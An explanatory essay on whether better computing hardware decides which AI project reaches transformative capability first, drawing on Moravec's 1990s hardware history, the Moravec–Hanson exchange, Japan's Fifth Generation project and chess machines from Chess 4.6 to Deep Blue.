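# Does access to the best computing hardware decide which AI project gets there first?

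## What does it mean to say that hardware decides who gets there first?

At any given time, a few computers are far faster or larger than the rest, and only a few artificial intelligence (AI) projects can use them. Some forecasters think the project with the earliest and largest access to these computers will be the first to reach transformative capability, meaning roughly AI that can change society as much as the industrial revolution did. A project here may be a company, a university group or a state programme.

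Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) argue in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that no single firm or country is likely to stay dominant in AI without better access to computing power than its rivals have. The roboticist Hans Moravec made an older version of this argument in *Power and Presence* (1998). He wrote that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive, and that most AI research had spent decades on very weak computers. He saw chess as a visible exception, because its prestige attracted large computer companies, and guessed that petroleum exploration and intelligence gathering were less visible ones. On this account, money and machines go to narrow projects that offer prestige or profit, and general research gets too little.

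Moravec's claim is mostly about timing, that nobody builds an intelligent machine before the hardware is fast enough, while the modern claim is about who builds one first. Every project could need fast hardware without access to it determining the winner, if several projects obtain it in the same year.

"Decides" is also a strong word. Mertens and colleagues argue that a developer without superior access will probably fall behind, but not that superior access guarantees success. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) also expect the largest spenders to reach new capabilities first, but they note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a very large training run is a hard engineering problem and that plenty of chips do not ensure a powerful model. The claim worth testing is therefore that, among projects with competent staff, the one that gets more hardware sooner usually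 gets there first.

### Compute, training and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation that an AI project has available or uses. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) separates two meanings of the word. The first is the total number of arithmetic operations in a piece of work, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The second is the rate at which the available machines can perform operations. Older sources give this rate in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Newer ones often give it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the machines' combined speed.

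By Barnett's figures, a thousand H100s can perform about 10^18 operations per second. At full speed, they would finish 10^24 operations in just under twelve days, while a hundred would need almost four months. A project with fewer chips can therefore sometimes do the same work later, which is why much of the argument over hardware is about timing.

Most AI work runs on specialised chips. A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs many calculations at the same time, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a US government commission on China. The tensor processing unit (TPU), a Google design, handles a narrower range of mathematics, mainly operations on large matrices. Developers join such chips into clusters. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster as any amount of compute that can be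 viewed as a single system.

During training, a model learns from data by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. Inference is using the trained model to answer questions or do work. Both need chips, and both can increase capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "reasoning systems" that give better answers by using extra compute during inference to work through intermediate steps.

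Compute is one of several inputs to AI development. Sastry and colleagues also list data and algorithms, with human talent underlying all three. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead, because better training data can also reduce the compute needed.

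Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. If a project buys 3 times as many chips and adopts methods that are twice as efficient, its effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 2 = 6. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, further splits compute into dollars spent and operations per dollar. A project would also get a sixfold increase by spending twice as much on chips that give 1.5 times as many operations per dollar and using methods that are twice as efficient.

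The multiplication is a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) allows the gain from a new method to vary with the size of the training run. If the method in the example were worth a factor of 4 at the larger scale, effective compute would rise twelvefold. A project that could not afford the larger run would not get the full gain, so a better method would widen the gap between rich and poor projects.

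### The four links

The claim that hardware decides the winner is a chain:

1. Money buys hardware.
2. Hardware reaches some projects before others.
3. More hardware gives more capability.
4. A lead in capability lasts long enough for its holder to be first.

All four steps have to hold. If each had a probability of 0.8 and they were independent, the probability that all four hold would be about 0.41. They are probably not independent, for a reason given below, but finding each step plausible can easily lead to too much confidence in the conclusion.

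Pilz and colleagues use two functions to describe how investment turns into performance. Hardware price performance, f_h, turns an investment i into a compute budget, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns that budget into performance p, which gives p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time, so the same money buys better performance each year.

A project can't buy better hardware if manufacturers have no chips to sell or a government forbids the sale. Extra money also helps less once a project can afford the fastest machine anyone can build. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, observed that the US government had ordered a computer twice as fast as the best at the time, at a price of $94 million. He concluded that even massive extra funding would buy only a modest gain in the short term. A very rich project and a fairly rich one would then end up with similar machines.

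When a project can get hardware is a separate question from how much it can spend. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) argues that high fixed costs favour firms that can reserve scarce capacity years in advance. Pilz and colleagues add that companies which design their own chips probably get to use them earlier and more cheaply. Bostrom allowed that researchers in general AI might have to wait up to a decade after the best experimental supercomputers reached the power of a human brain before they could use machines as fast. Access to chips can be unequal because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, the owner of a physical object can keep others from using it, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share. Access would be equal if every project could rent the same machines, in the same quantity, at the same time.

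The step from hardware to capability can fail in more ways. Performance may approach a ceiling, as when a system already recognises nearly every handwritten digit. Suitable data may run out. A rival may have better methods, though with a third of the chips it would need to be three times as efficient to draw level. Mertens and colleagues attribute differences between models to scale, progress shared across the field, the developer's own techniques, and the peculiarities of single models. Shared progress does little to change the ranking, but a developer's own techniques can change it. However, Barnett notes that researchers need compute to discover and test new methods, so a hardware lead may also help to produce a lead in efficiency.

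Pilz and colleagues use "performance" to mean a direct measurement, such as a model's error in predicting the next word, and "capability" to mean the real problems the model can solve. A capability may appear abruptly even though performance improves smoothly. A modest hardware lead could therefore matter enormously or hardly at all, depending on whether the leader has crossed a capability threshold that the follower hasn't.

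Finally, the lead has to last. The lag is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more projects can reach it. The performance effect lets the same spending buy better performance. In their example, a large investor reaches some "Capability X" first, a medium-sized company follows, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the large investor has reached more advanced capabilities. The leader loses this advantage if it publishes its weights, if someone steals them, or if performance hits a ceiling and followers catch up.

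A lead measured today does not determine which project will be ahead when transformative capability arrives. Suppose one project leads by six months and transformative capability is five years away. If the project maintains its lead throughout, it gets there six months early. If a rival outspends it in the third year, the original lead may not matter. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* describes one way to maintain a lead, in which compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. Because this loop connects the end of the chain to its beginning, the four probabilities are unlikely to be independent.

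### Rich against poor, and narrow against general

People discussing hardware often confuse two comparisons. The first is between a rich project and a poor project of the same kind, such as two companies that both train general chatbots. The second is between a narrow project, which builds a system for one task or field, and a general-purpose project, which builds a system for many unrelated tasks.

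The question is fairly clear when two projects are of the same kind, because both can take the same tests and one can ask how much of the difference in their results comes from compute. A chess machine and a general research program have no such common scale, since the chess machine may be the best in the world at chess and useless at everything else. Its success would show that hardware can help a narrow project reach a narrow goal, but not whether a general project with more compute would beat one with less.

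Moravec's complaint is about how machines are divided between narrow and general work. It rests partly on his estimate that a general-purpose machine may use ten times the resources of one specialised for a task. However, its owner can reprogram it when the task changes, while a specialised machine needs replacing. This trade-off between machines does not necessarily apply to projects, since developers use TPUs, which are specialised chips, to train general-purpose models.

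The line between narrow and general is also partly a convention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts models that predict the structures of diverse classes of molecules as general-purpose, because users can adapt them to several tasks. A project confined to biology is better classed as narrow when asking who reaches transformative capability first, because the issue is whether work in one field could be enough.

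### What counts as "there", and what counts as "first"

The standard definition of the goal comes from Holden Karnofsky, writing in 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Transformative AI is AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which a system can pass in any of three ways:

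- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- It could perform tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at a cost similar to that of human workers.
- It could itself be the main driver of the transition, for example as a technology of surveillance or an autonomous weapon.

The bar is very high. In a later note for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser finds that the industrial revolution changed measures of human well-being and empowerment far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) applies the same standard and concludes that even widespread AI surveillance, as it then existed, fell far short.

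Later forecasts adopted the term "transformative AI" and tied it to compute. Ajeya Cotra's "Bio Anchors" explicitly forecasts transformative AI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that Cotra converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in training compute. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* also ends with a probability distribution over the date of transformative AI. Davidson's report instead forecasts artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that could readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

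The difference between the two definitions matters for narrow projects. Karnofsky deliberately allowed for AI that transforms the world through a few fields while lacking many human abilities, so a system that greatly accelerated one important science might qualify. It would not qualify under Davidson's definition, although he allows that many narrow systems working together could. A forecaster who switches between the definitions can therefore give narrow projects different odds without learning anything new about them.

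"First" is ambiguous too. A project may be first to build a system with the required abilities, first to deploy it widely, or first to profit from it. Most of the system's effects may come long after it is built. Muehlhauser suggests that the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, when most of its impact still lay ahead. Wide deployment needs enough chips to run many copies of the system, so a competitor with more chips could deploy first even if another project built first.

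Projects must also divide their chips between earning money and doing research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models how developers split their compute among customer services, capability research and safety research. In its main calibration, the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. If a project with 400,000 chips gives a quarter of them to research and a rival with 200,000 gives three quarters, the rival has 150,000 research chips and the larger project has 100,000. At equal capability, the model implies that the rival advances about 22% faster, despite having half as many chips in total. The larger project may meanwhile earn more from its customers, and could spend that income on the next generation of chips.

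How long a lead must last depends on which of these meanings is intended. A week's lead is enough to be the first to build. Making a profit usually requires a longer lead, because the leader has to win customers before others offer something similar. Pilz and colleagues describe two exceptions. A company that builds its model into products people already use may keep those customers after it loses its technical advantage. In a contest such as algorithmic trading, where the gain comes from beating an opponent, a very small advantage can bring most of the reward.

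## Why did most AI research have so little computing power from 1960 to 1990?

Between 1960 and 1990, AI laboratories used almost all of the improvement in computers to buy cheaper machines rather than faster ones. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimates that general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold over those thirty years, while the power available to most AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS.

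### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

The few AI centres of the 1950s had the largest computers of the day, because governments and companies hoped for large benefits to defence and commerce. By 1960 the first reasoning and translation programs had disappointed their backers. According to Moravec, the US government kept funding AI mainly because Sputnik had made officials wary of another Soviet surprise, but it now paid for medium-sized machines. Support for military research fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended, so laboratories used ageing equipment for most of the 1970s. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but by then more groups were sharing it.

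| Period | Typical AI machine | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | As much as a 1998 supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid to late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

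These prices are approximate, and Moravec's accounts differ slightly. In *Power and Presence*, he writes that AI researchers were still using $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s. The later $10,000 workstation cost a thousandth as much. If speed rose in proportion to price, a laboratory that kept spending $10 million per machine would have had roughly 1,000 MIPS by the late 1980s. Supercomputers did reach about that speed, performing about a billion calculations per second in 1990.

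The speed gap between the computers used in AI research and the leading computers therefore grew from almost nothing in the 1950s. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, put the largest scientific computers at about 100 times the speed of the PDP-10 model that was then standard in AI. By 1990, the leading computers were about a thousand times as fast as those used in AI research.

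Moravec wrote that essay midway through the stall, while working on computer vision at Stanford, and he estimated the shortfall by comparing computers with human vision. By his figures, the human visual system applies about 10,000 simple operations per second to a whole million-point image. A PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He lowered this to about 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. He also thought his colleagues had stopped discussing the problem, partly from wishful thinking and partly from fear that admitting it would make AI look impractical and cost them funding. If he was right, AI researchers were partly responsible for the shortage.

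### Faster machines after 1990

By 1990 a 1 MIPS machine was so cheap that buyers had little reason to want a cheaper one, so further improvements went into speed. Personal computers reached 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997, according to Moravec. The best machines available to individual AI programs were somewhat faster, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

Moravec ties particular abilities to particular speeds, mostly from thirty years of work on robot vision:

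- 1 MIPS is enough to track a white line or spot against a mottled background.
- 10 MIPS can follow complex grey patches, as cruise missiles and early self-driving vans did.
- 100 MIPS can follow a road.
- 1,000 MIPS gives a robot a coarse three-dimensional sense of its surroundings.
- 10,000 MIPS can find three-dimensional objects in clutter.

The last of these is an extrapolation. Programs had done the task in about an hour at 10 MIPS, and the same work would take 3.6 seconds at 10,000 MIPS. A slow computer could therefore find the object, but a robot picking parts out of a bin can't take an hour over each one. Longer waits are more acceptable in mathematics. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP settled a sixty-year-old conjecture after running for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS it would have needed almost five years, which is possible in principle, but few researchers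 would try it.

Reading and speech programs also improved as machines got faster. Good programs for reading printed text appeared at about 10 MIPS and used hand-built letter detectors. Past 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, handled a vocabulary of several thousand words from any English speaker. It ran on a 15 MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special circuitry.

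All this fits Moravec's account, but besides running on a faster processor, Sphinx II had learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers. Moravec thinks faster machines made this kind of learning worthwhile, which is plausible, but we can't tell from the dates alone how much of the improvement came from the processor and how much from the recordings.

### Whose computer sets the pace?

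In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether Moravec thought the pace of AI research depended on the median researcher's computer or on the best computer any AI researcher had. If it depends on the median, a funder could speed up AI greatly by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depends on the best, a chart of typical machines is the wrong evidence, and Moravec needed to say what the best-equipped researchers had between 1960 and 1990. Hanson believed that some of them had used Connection Machines, parallel computers with thousands of small processors.

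Moravec replied to Hanson that almost nobody in AI had a much better machine than was typical for the field. Only a handful of supercomputers existed, and most were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Even the national weather service had to use cheaper machines. Chess programs were an exception, because they ran on machines that manufacturers were testing before shipping them to the weapons laboratories.

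He said the main reason was money, and that even if the few million dollars spent on AI over decades had been pooled, they would not have bought a serious supercomputer, let alone paid for its upkeep. His own figures from 1978 seem to contradict this. A PDP-10 system had cost about half a million dollars when new and the largest computers cost about $10 million, so the price of twenty PDP-10s would have bought one machine 100 times as fast as each of them. Running it would have cost extra, and twenty laboratories would have had to agree to share it. Still, it seems the field could have afforded at least one much faster machine if enough people had wanted it.

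Many AI researchers did not think they needed more computing power. Moravec gave this as a minor reason for the shortage, and blamed his former adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, for teaching generations of students that more power was unnecessary. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls McCarthy joking that human-level AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins" but no faster computers. The description is fair, because McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a computer needs a great deal of calculation to match people at a task, its programmers have not understood the mechanisms people use.

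McCarthy's view is hard to refute, because an undiscovered program might run well on a computer from 1977. But nobody has found such a program, and a laboratory that followed his view would have had no reason to buy the faster machines on which vision and speech programs later improved.

The Connection Machine turned out to be a poor test of what a better-equipped AI researcher could do, because its computing power was hard to use. Thinking Machines, which made it, gave or sold several CM-2 models, with 4,096 processors each, to AI laboratories. Moravec tried one in 1992, during a sabbatical at the company. His program combined a robot's sensor readings into a map and had to keep aligning two separate grids. Communication between the processors was slow, and though he arranged the program in half a dozen ways, he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 from the workstation on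 his desk. Two workstations would have been just as fast, cheaper, and much easier to program.

He told Hanson that other users had the same experience and that the machines in AI laboratories got little use. The successor, the CM-5, had a more flexible network, but the smallest version cost a few million dollars, and no AI project that he knew of could afford it. A machine's nominal speed was therefore a poor guide to what a project could do with it. For the same reasons, the period has hardly any examples of a general AI project with far better hardware than its rivals, so one can't check whether such a project would have pulled ahead.

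### Were the slow fields short of speed or of knowledge?

Hanson's second objection was that Moravec took his examples of progress keeping pace with hardware from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they seemed to need fast computers. They chose problems that seemed to depend on the knowledge built into a program, and they blamed slow progress on the huge amount that someone would have to encode. If they were right, Moravec had picked the fields where his claim was most likely to be true, and had no particular reason to extend it to the others.

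Moravec answered that those researchers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to achieve full intelligence by copying only conscious thought. He argued that most human intuition is unconscious, and that reproducing it would take trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson noticed the knowledge requirement. If a program needs that much knowledge, faster hardware may not determine how quickly researchers acquire it.

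Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody gave a few researchers 100 trillion operations per second overnight, although he still thought computer power was the limiting factor in 1998. A hundred trillion operations per second is 100 million MIPS, his own estimate of what a human-level machine needs, so he was accepting that a project could have all the necessary hardware and still have a good deal of work to do.

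EQP is some evidence for Moravec's view, because proving theorems is abstract reasoning and a faster computer clearly helped. Common sense is a harder case, and nobody in the exchange gave an example of a program that gained common sense from a faster computer.

### Fewer researchers with bigger computers

The two men also argued about what would have happened if someone had concentrated the available machines. Moravec imagined confiscating the computers of 99% of AI sites and giving them to the remaining 1%, which would each then have 100 times the power. He estimated that this would put them about seven years ahead, since computers were doubling in power every year and 100 is between six and seven doublings. By the doubling times he gives elsewhere, the head start would have been longer during the stall, at about ten years in the 1980s, when power doubled every 18 months, and thirteen in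 the 1960s and 1970s, when it doubled every two years.

He thought the political reaction would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that each of the favoured 1% would still have had ten times as much money as before, so by Moravec's logic the scheme would still have been worth doing.

Moravec responded with a small model. In it, a researcher and a baseline workstation each cost $100,000 a year, so 1,000 researchers with one workstation each cost $200 million a year. The workstation has 100 MIPS in year 1. The cost of computing halves every year, and a researcher who spends twice as much on it gets twice the power. Full human performance takes 100 million MIPS. Moravec got that number by estimating that a 1,000 MIPS computer could do the work of the retina, then multiplying by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times larger. The baseline machine therefore has to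 become a million times faster, which takes about 20 doublings, so human-level AI arrives in about year 20.

If the budget stays the same but only N researchers remain, their salaries cost N × $100,000 and the rest goes to hardware. Each researcher then has 2,000/N − 1 times the baseline computing power, and the number of years gained is the base-2 logarithm of that multiple.

| Researchers | Hardware per researcher per year | Multiple of baseline | Years gained | Moravec's figure | Researcher-years before arrival |
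|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 500 | $300,000 | 3 | 1.6 | 1 | 9,200 |
| 125 | $1.5 million | 15 | 3.9 | 3 | 2,000 |
| 10 | $19.9 million | 199 | 7.6 | 6 | 120 |

Moravec's gains are smaller because he seems to have redistributed the dismissed researchers' computers but forgotten their salaries. Under his calculation, firing half the staff doubles the hardware per researcher, but spending the saved salaries on hardware as well would triple it. With ten researchers left, he gives each a $10 million machine, though the full budget would buy each of them one almost twice as large.

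The gain is modest for such drastic measures on either set of numbers. Dismissing 99% of the researchers would bring the hardware forward by less than eight years, because each further year gained requires twice as much computing power per researcher. Moravec told another commentator that he preferred to work patiently and wait for prices to fall, since computing power increases only linearly with spending but exponentially with time.

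Anders Sandberg, who also commented on the paper, thought the 100 million MIPS figure might be ten or a hundred times too low. A hundredfold error would delay human-level AI by six or seven years in every row of the table, but the advantage of the smaller groups would stay the same. Concentrating the hardware changes who builds the first human-level machine much more than it changes when most people can afford one. In the ten-person case, the first machine would cost $19.9 million a year to run. That cost would fall to $100,000 only in year 20, when the baseline project would have had a human-level machine anyway.

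Moravec doubted that ten people could do it at all. He thought AI would take a great deal of trial and error, much of it dependent on luck, and that researchers would need to make enough attempts to get lucky. The last column of the table shows how strong this objection is, since the ten researchers would have about 120 researcher-years to make every discovery that the original thousand made in 20,000.

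Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without a production function, a rule for how many successful trials a given number of researchers with given machines complete each year. Suppose the discoveries take 2,000 researcher-years whatever the hardware. A team of 125 would finish them in year 16, just as its machines became fast enough. The full 1,000 researchers would finish in 2 years and then wait 18 more for the hardware, while a team of 10 would need 200 years. This overstates the small team's time, because faster machines also make trials faster, but it shows why the best size lies between the extremes. Hanson added that if adding researchers did not reduce efficiency, the sensible plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

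Moravec had once wanted a concentrated effort himself. In 1974 he estimated that matching the brain would take about a trillion operations per second, and that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach this in ten years for a few billion dollars, perhaps by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. By the end of the 1970s, Moravec recalls, it was clear that nobody would pay for such a project. If it had met its target, its computer would have had 1% of the power he thought necessary in 1998.

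### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's government did build large computers specifically for AI. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and set up an institute called ICOT to run it. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) gives the goal as a prototype with about a thousand processors that could make 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second. The researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them, and designed special processors to run it quickly.

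The Fifth Generation project lasted eleven years. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. That is roughly $380,000 per engineer per year, nearly twice the combined cost of a researcher and a workstation in Moravec's model.

ICOT did get its hardware. The largest machine, the PIM/p, had 512 processors, and the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* calls the system the fastest and largest in the world for processing knowledge. Stickel's *Report on ICOT* (1992) confirms that the project met its goal of 100 million inferences per second. A technical summary, *What is PIM?*, puts the full machine's speed at about 3,600 MIPS, or 180 times that of the workstation on Moravec's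 desk in 1992. As with the Connection Machine, this figure deserves some caution because it appears to come from multiplying one processor's speed on a very simple list-joining program by 512.

Japan's Fifth Generation project did not lead to machine intelligence. A June 1992 New York Times article, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its ambitious goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted.

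McCarthy had predicted roughly this nine years earlier. In his draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), which reviewed their book about the project, he wrote that building parallel machines for logic programming was straightforward engineering and would probably succeed, but that common-sense reasoning required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, he was told "no-one".

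So dedicated hardware was not enough, at least with this choice of software. In the 1998 exchange, the Polish researcher Włodzisław Duch cited the project against Moravec, arguing that an intelligent machine needs the right structure as well as speed. Moravec could reply that the hardware was still far too weak, since even at 3,600 MIPS the PIM/p had less than 1/27,000 of the power he thought a human-level machine needed. The project is better evidence that fast hardware is not sufficient than that it is unnecessary.

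The project's researchers did achieve other things. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called it an outstanding success for showing that logic could be a single framework for designing both machines and software. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, thought its most important and least noticed result was a generation of well-trained computer scientists. These evaluators were friendly to the project. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, joked that a "Logic Programming Mafia" had dominated the evaluation workshop to keep ICOT alive. Yet most of the speakers there thought the hardware would matter less in the long run than the software, and some considered the investment in hardware a mistake. Their doubts about the hardware are more credible because they had good reason to praise the project.

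Stickel's explanation is that the makers of a specialised processor must recover its development costs from a small market, while sales of a general-purpose processor pay for improvements that eventually make it competitive even at tasks it is poorly suited to. Bibel observed that general-purpose machines had usually caught up by the time a specialised one was ready, although he expected specialised machines to win in the end. Moravec reported the same pattern in robotics, where home-made vision computers took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power more cheaply.

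Outsiders also could not run most of ICOT's software without one of the project's own machines. The institute spent its last two years fixing this. By the time *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994) compared the two approaches, ICOT had adapted its programming language to run on ordinary UNIX workstations.

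## Why did chess get the big machines, and what did they buy?

In 1978, when most AI programs ran at about one million instructions per second, the chess program Chess 4.6 ran on a Control Data Cyber 176 supercomputer. Wall's *CHESS x.x Chess Program* (2020) reports that the program examined 2.5 million positions in three minutes, or about 14,000 per second. It beat the US champion, Walter Browne, though Browne was playing 43 other games at the same time. Nineteen years later, IBM's Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions per second and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match.

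### Why speed helps a chess program

Nearly all chess programs of this period followed a design that Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It then scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up features such as material and king safety. Finally, it picks the move that leads to the best score if both sides play well.

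A ply is one move by one player. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves per ply. Looking four plies ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six plies ahead means examining a million. Looking further ahead therefore takes much more computation, but a faster computer can do it with no change to the program. Few other AI programs of the time could turn speed into better results so easily.

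Programmers could also make the search more efficient. Once a program has found one reply that refutes a bad move, it can skip the other replies. This idea, called alpha-beta pruning, roughly doubles the depth a program can reach if the program considers good moves first. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips, writes in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that the machine searched nearly 40 billion positions per move, and that without alpha-beta the same search could have taken up to 40 billion times as long. No hardware could have made up that difference, but alpha-beta was common knowledge, so it gave no project an advantage over its rivals.

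The programmers of Chess 4.6 used a supercomputer that others had designed. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories instead built Belle, a computer that could only play chess. It cost $17,000 and by 1980 could examine 160,000 positions per second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Belle's main rival, Cray Blitz, ran on supercomputers that cost about $10 million. Robert Hyatt, the chief author of Cray Blitz, recalls in the forum discussion *Question about Program called Belle* that his program did not become faster than Belle until 1986.

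Two more custom machines came from Carnegie Mellon University. Hitech, by Carl Ebeling and Hans Berliner, analysed 200,000 moves per second, according to the Computer History Museum. Deep Thought grew out of a project that a single student, Feng-hsiung Hsu, started in 1985. IBM took over the work in 1989, as Hsu recounts in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*. The speeds of Deep Thought and Deep Blue below come from *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001).

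| Machine | Date | Hardware | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess 4.6 | 1978 | Control Data supercomputer | 14,000 |
| Belle | 1980 | Custom circuits | 160,000 |
| Cray Blitz | 1984 | Cray supercomputer | 80,000 |
| Hitech | Mid-1980s | Custom circuits | 200,000 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | Usually two custom processors | 700,000 |
| Deep Blue, first match | 1996 | 216 custom chips | 50–100 million |
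| Deep Blue, rematch | 1997 | 480 custom chips | 126 million on average |

From 1978 to 1997 the speed of the leading chess machine rose about 9,000-fold, doubling roughly every 17 months. Ordinary computers improved at about the same rate, so chess machines were ahead because their builders started with fast hardware and kept buying speed.

### Why companies lent their computers

Moravec attributes chess's access to big machines to prestige. A chess tournament gave a computer maker a public contest with a clear winner, in a game that people associated with intelligence. Control Data lent machines, and its hardware consultant David Cahlander also joined the Chess 4.x team, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*. Cray Research gave the Cray Blitz program computer time from 1981. In *Cray Blitz* (1988), Hyatt, Gower and Nelson called their Cray X-MP the most powerful computer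 system available.

The companies also gave up little by lending their machines. Moravec had told Hanson that the machines were on test before delivery to the weapons laboratories, and the games took up only a few evenings. *look back cray blitz*, a history from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, says the organisers of the 1983 world championship scheduled games for evenings and Sundays, when businesses did not need their computers. The players in New York used small terminals connected by telephone to distant mainframes, and the organisers paid $45,000 in phone bills. Harry Nelson, a Livermore programmer who had joined the Cray Blitz team, also thought chess was a good demonstration of parallel computing, because several processors could share the search.

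Chess was unusually well suited to borrowing a supercomputer for a few evenings. Most of Cray Blitz was written in FORTRAN, so its programmers could work on it on other computers and use the supercomputer for the games. A robot vision project would have needed a fast machine almost every day. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) thought such projects were unlikely to get supercomputers, because physicists needed them for simulations that had no cheaper substitute. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available at low cost.

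So chess probably diverted few resources from general AI. The Crays would have gone to the weapons laboratories anyway, and Belle cost about a sixth as much as the $100,000 minicomputers that AI laboratories were buying in the early 1980s.

Borrowed hardware was also easy to lose. In January 1993 Hyatt posted a message for supercomputer sites, *Unusual computer time request*. He wrote that Cray could not supply a machine for the previous summer's world championship and could not supply one for the next event either. He asked whether anyone had a C90, then a top Cray model, idle for a Sunday and three evenings, and added that he was joking and would accept an older one.

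### How Deep Blue worked

Deep Blue combined an ordinary IBM supercomputer with chips that could only play chess. The supercomputer had 30 processors, each controlling 16 chess chips. In a 12-ply search, one processor searched the first four plies, which led to about a thousand positions. All 30 processors searched the next four, which brought the number to about a million, and the chips searched the last four and scored the positions.

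Deep Blue's general-purpose processors handled less than 1% of the positions but controlled two-thirds of the search depth, so the programmers could decide in software which lines to search more deeply. Along forcing lines, where a check or a threat leaves few sensible replies, Deep Blue looked about 40 plies ahead.

Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, so 480 of them had a theoretical maximum of about a billion. Hsu reports that the system sustained about 200 million. He also estimates that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position. At that rate, matching the whole system would take up to 8 trillion instructions per second, or 8 million MIPS.

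Moravec gives only 3 million MIPS, which implies about 15,000 instructions per position at the same speed. The speed varied with the position, and Campbell and colleagues report an average of 126 million positions per second for the longer searches in the 1997 match. At that speed, Hsu's estimate would fall to about 5 million MIPS. The MIPS estimates are all within a factor of three of one another.

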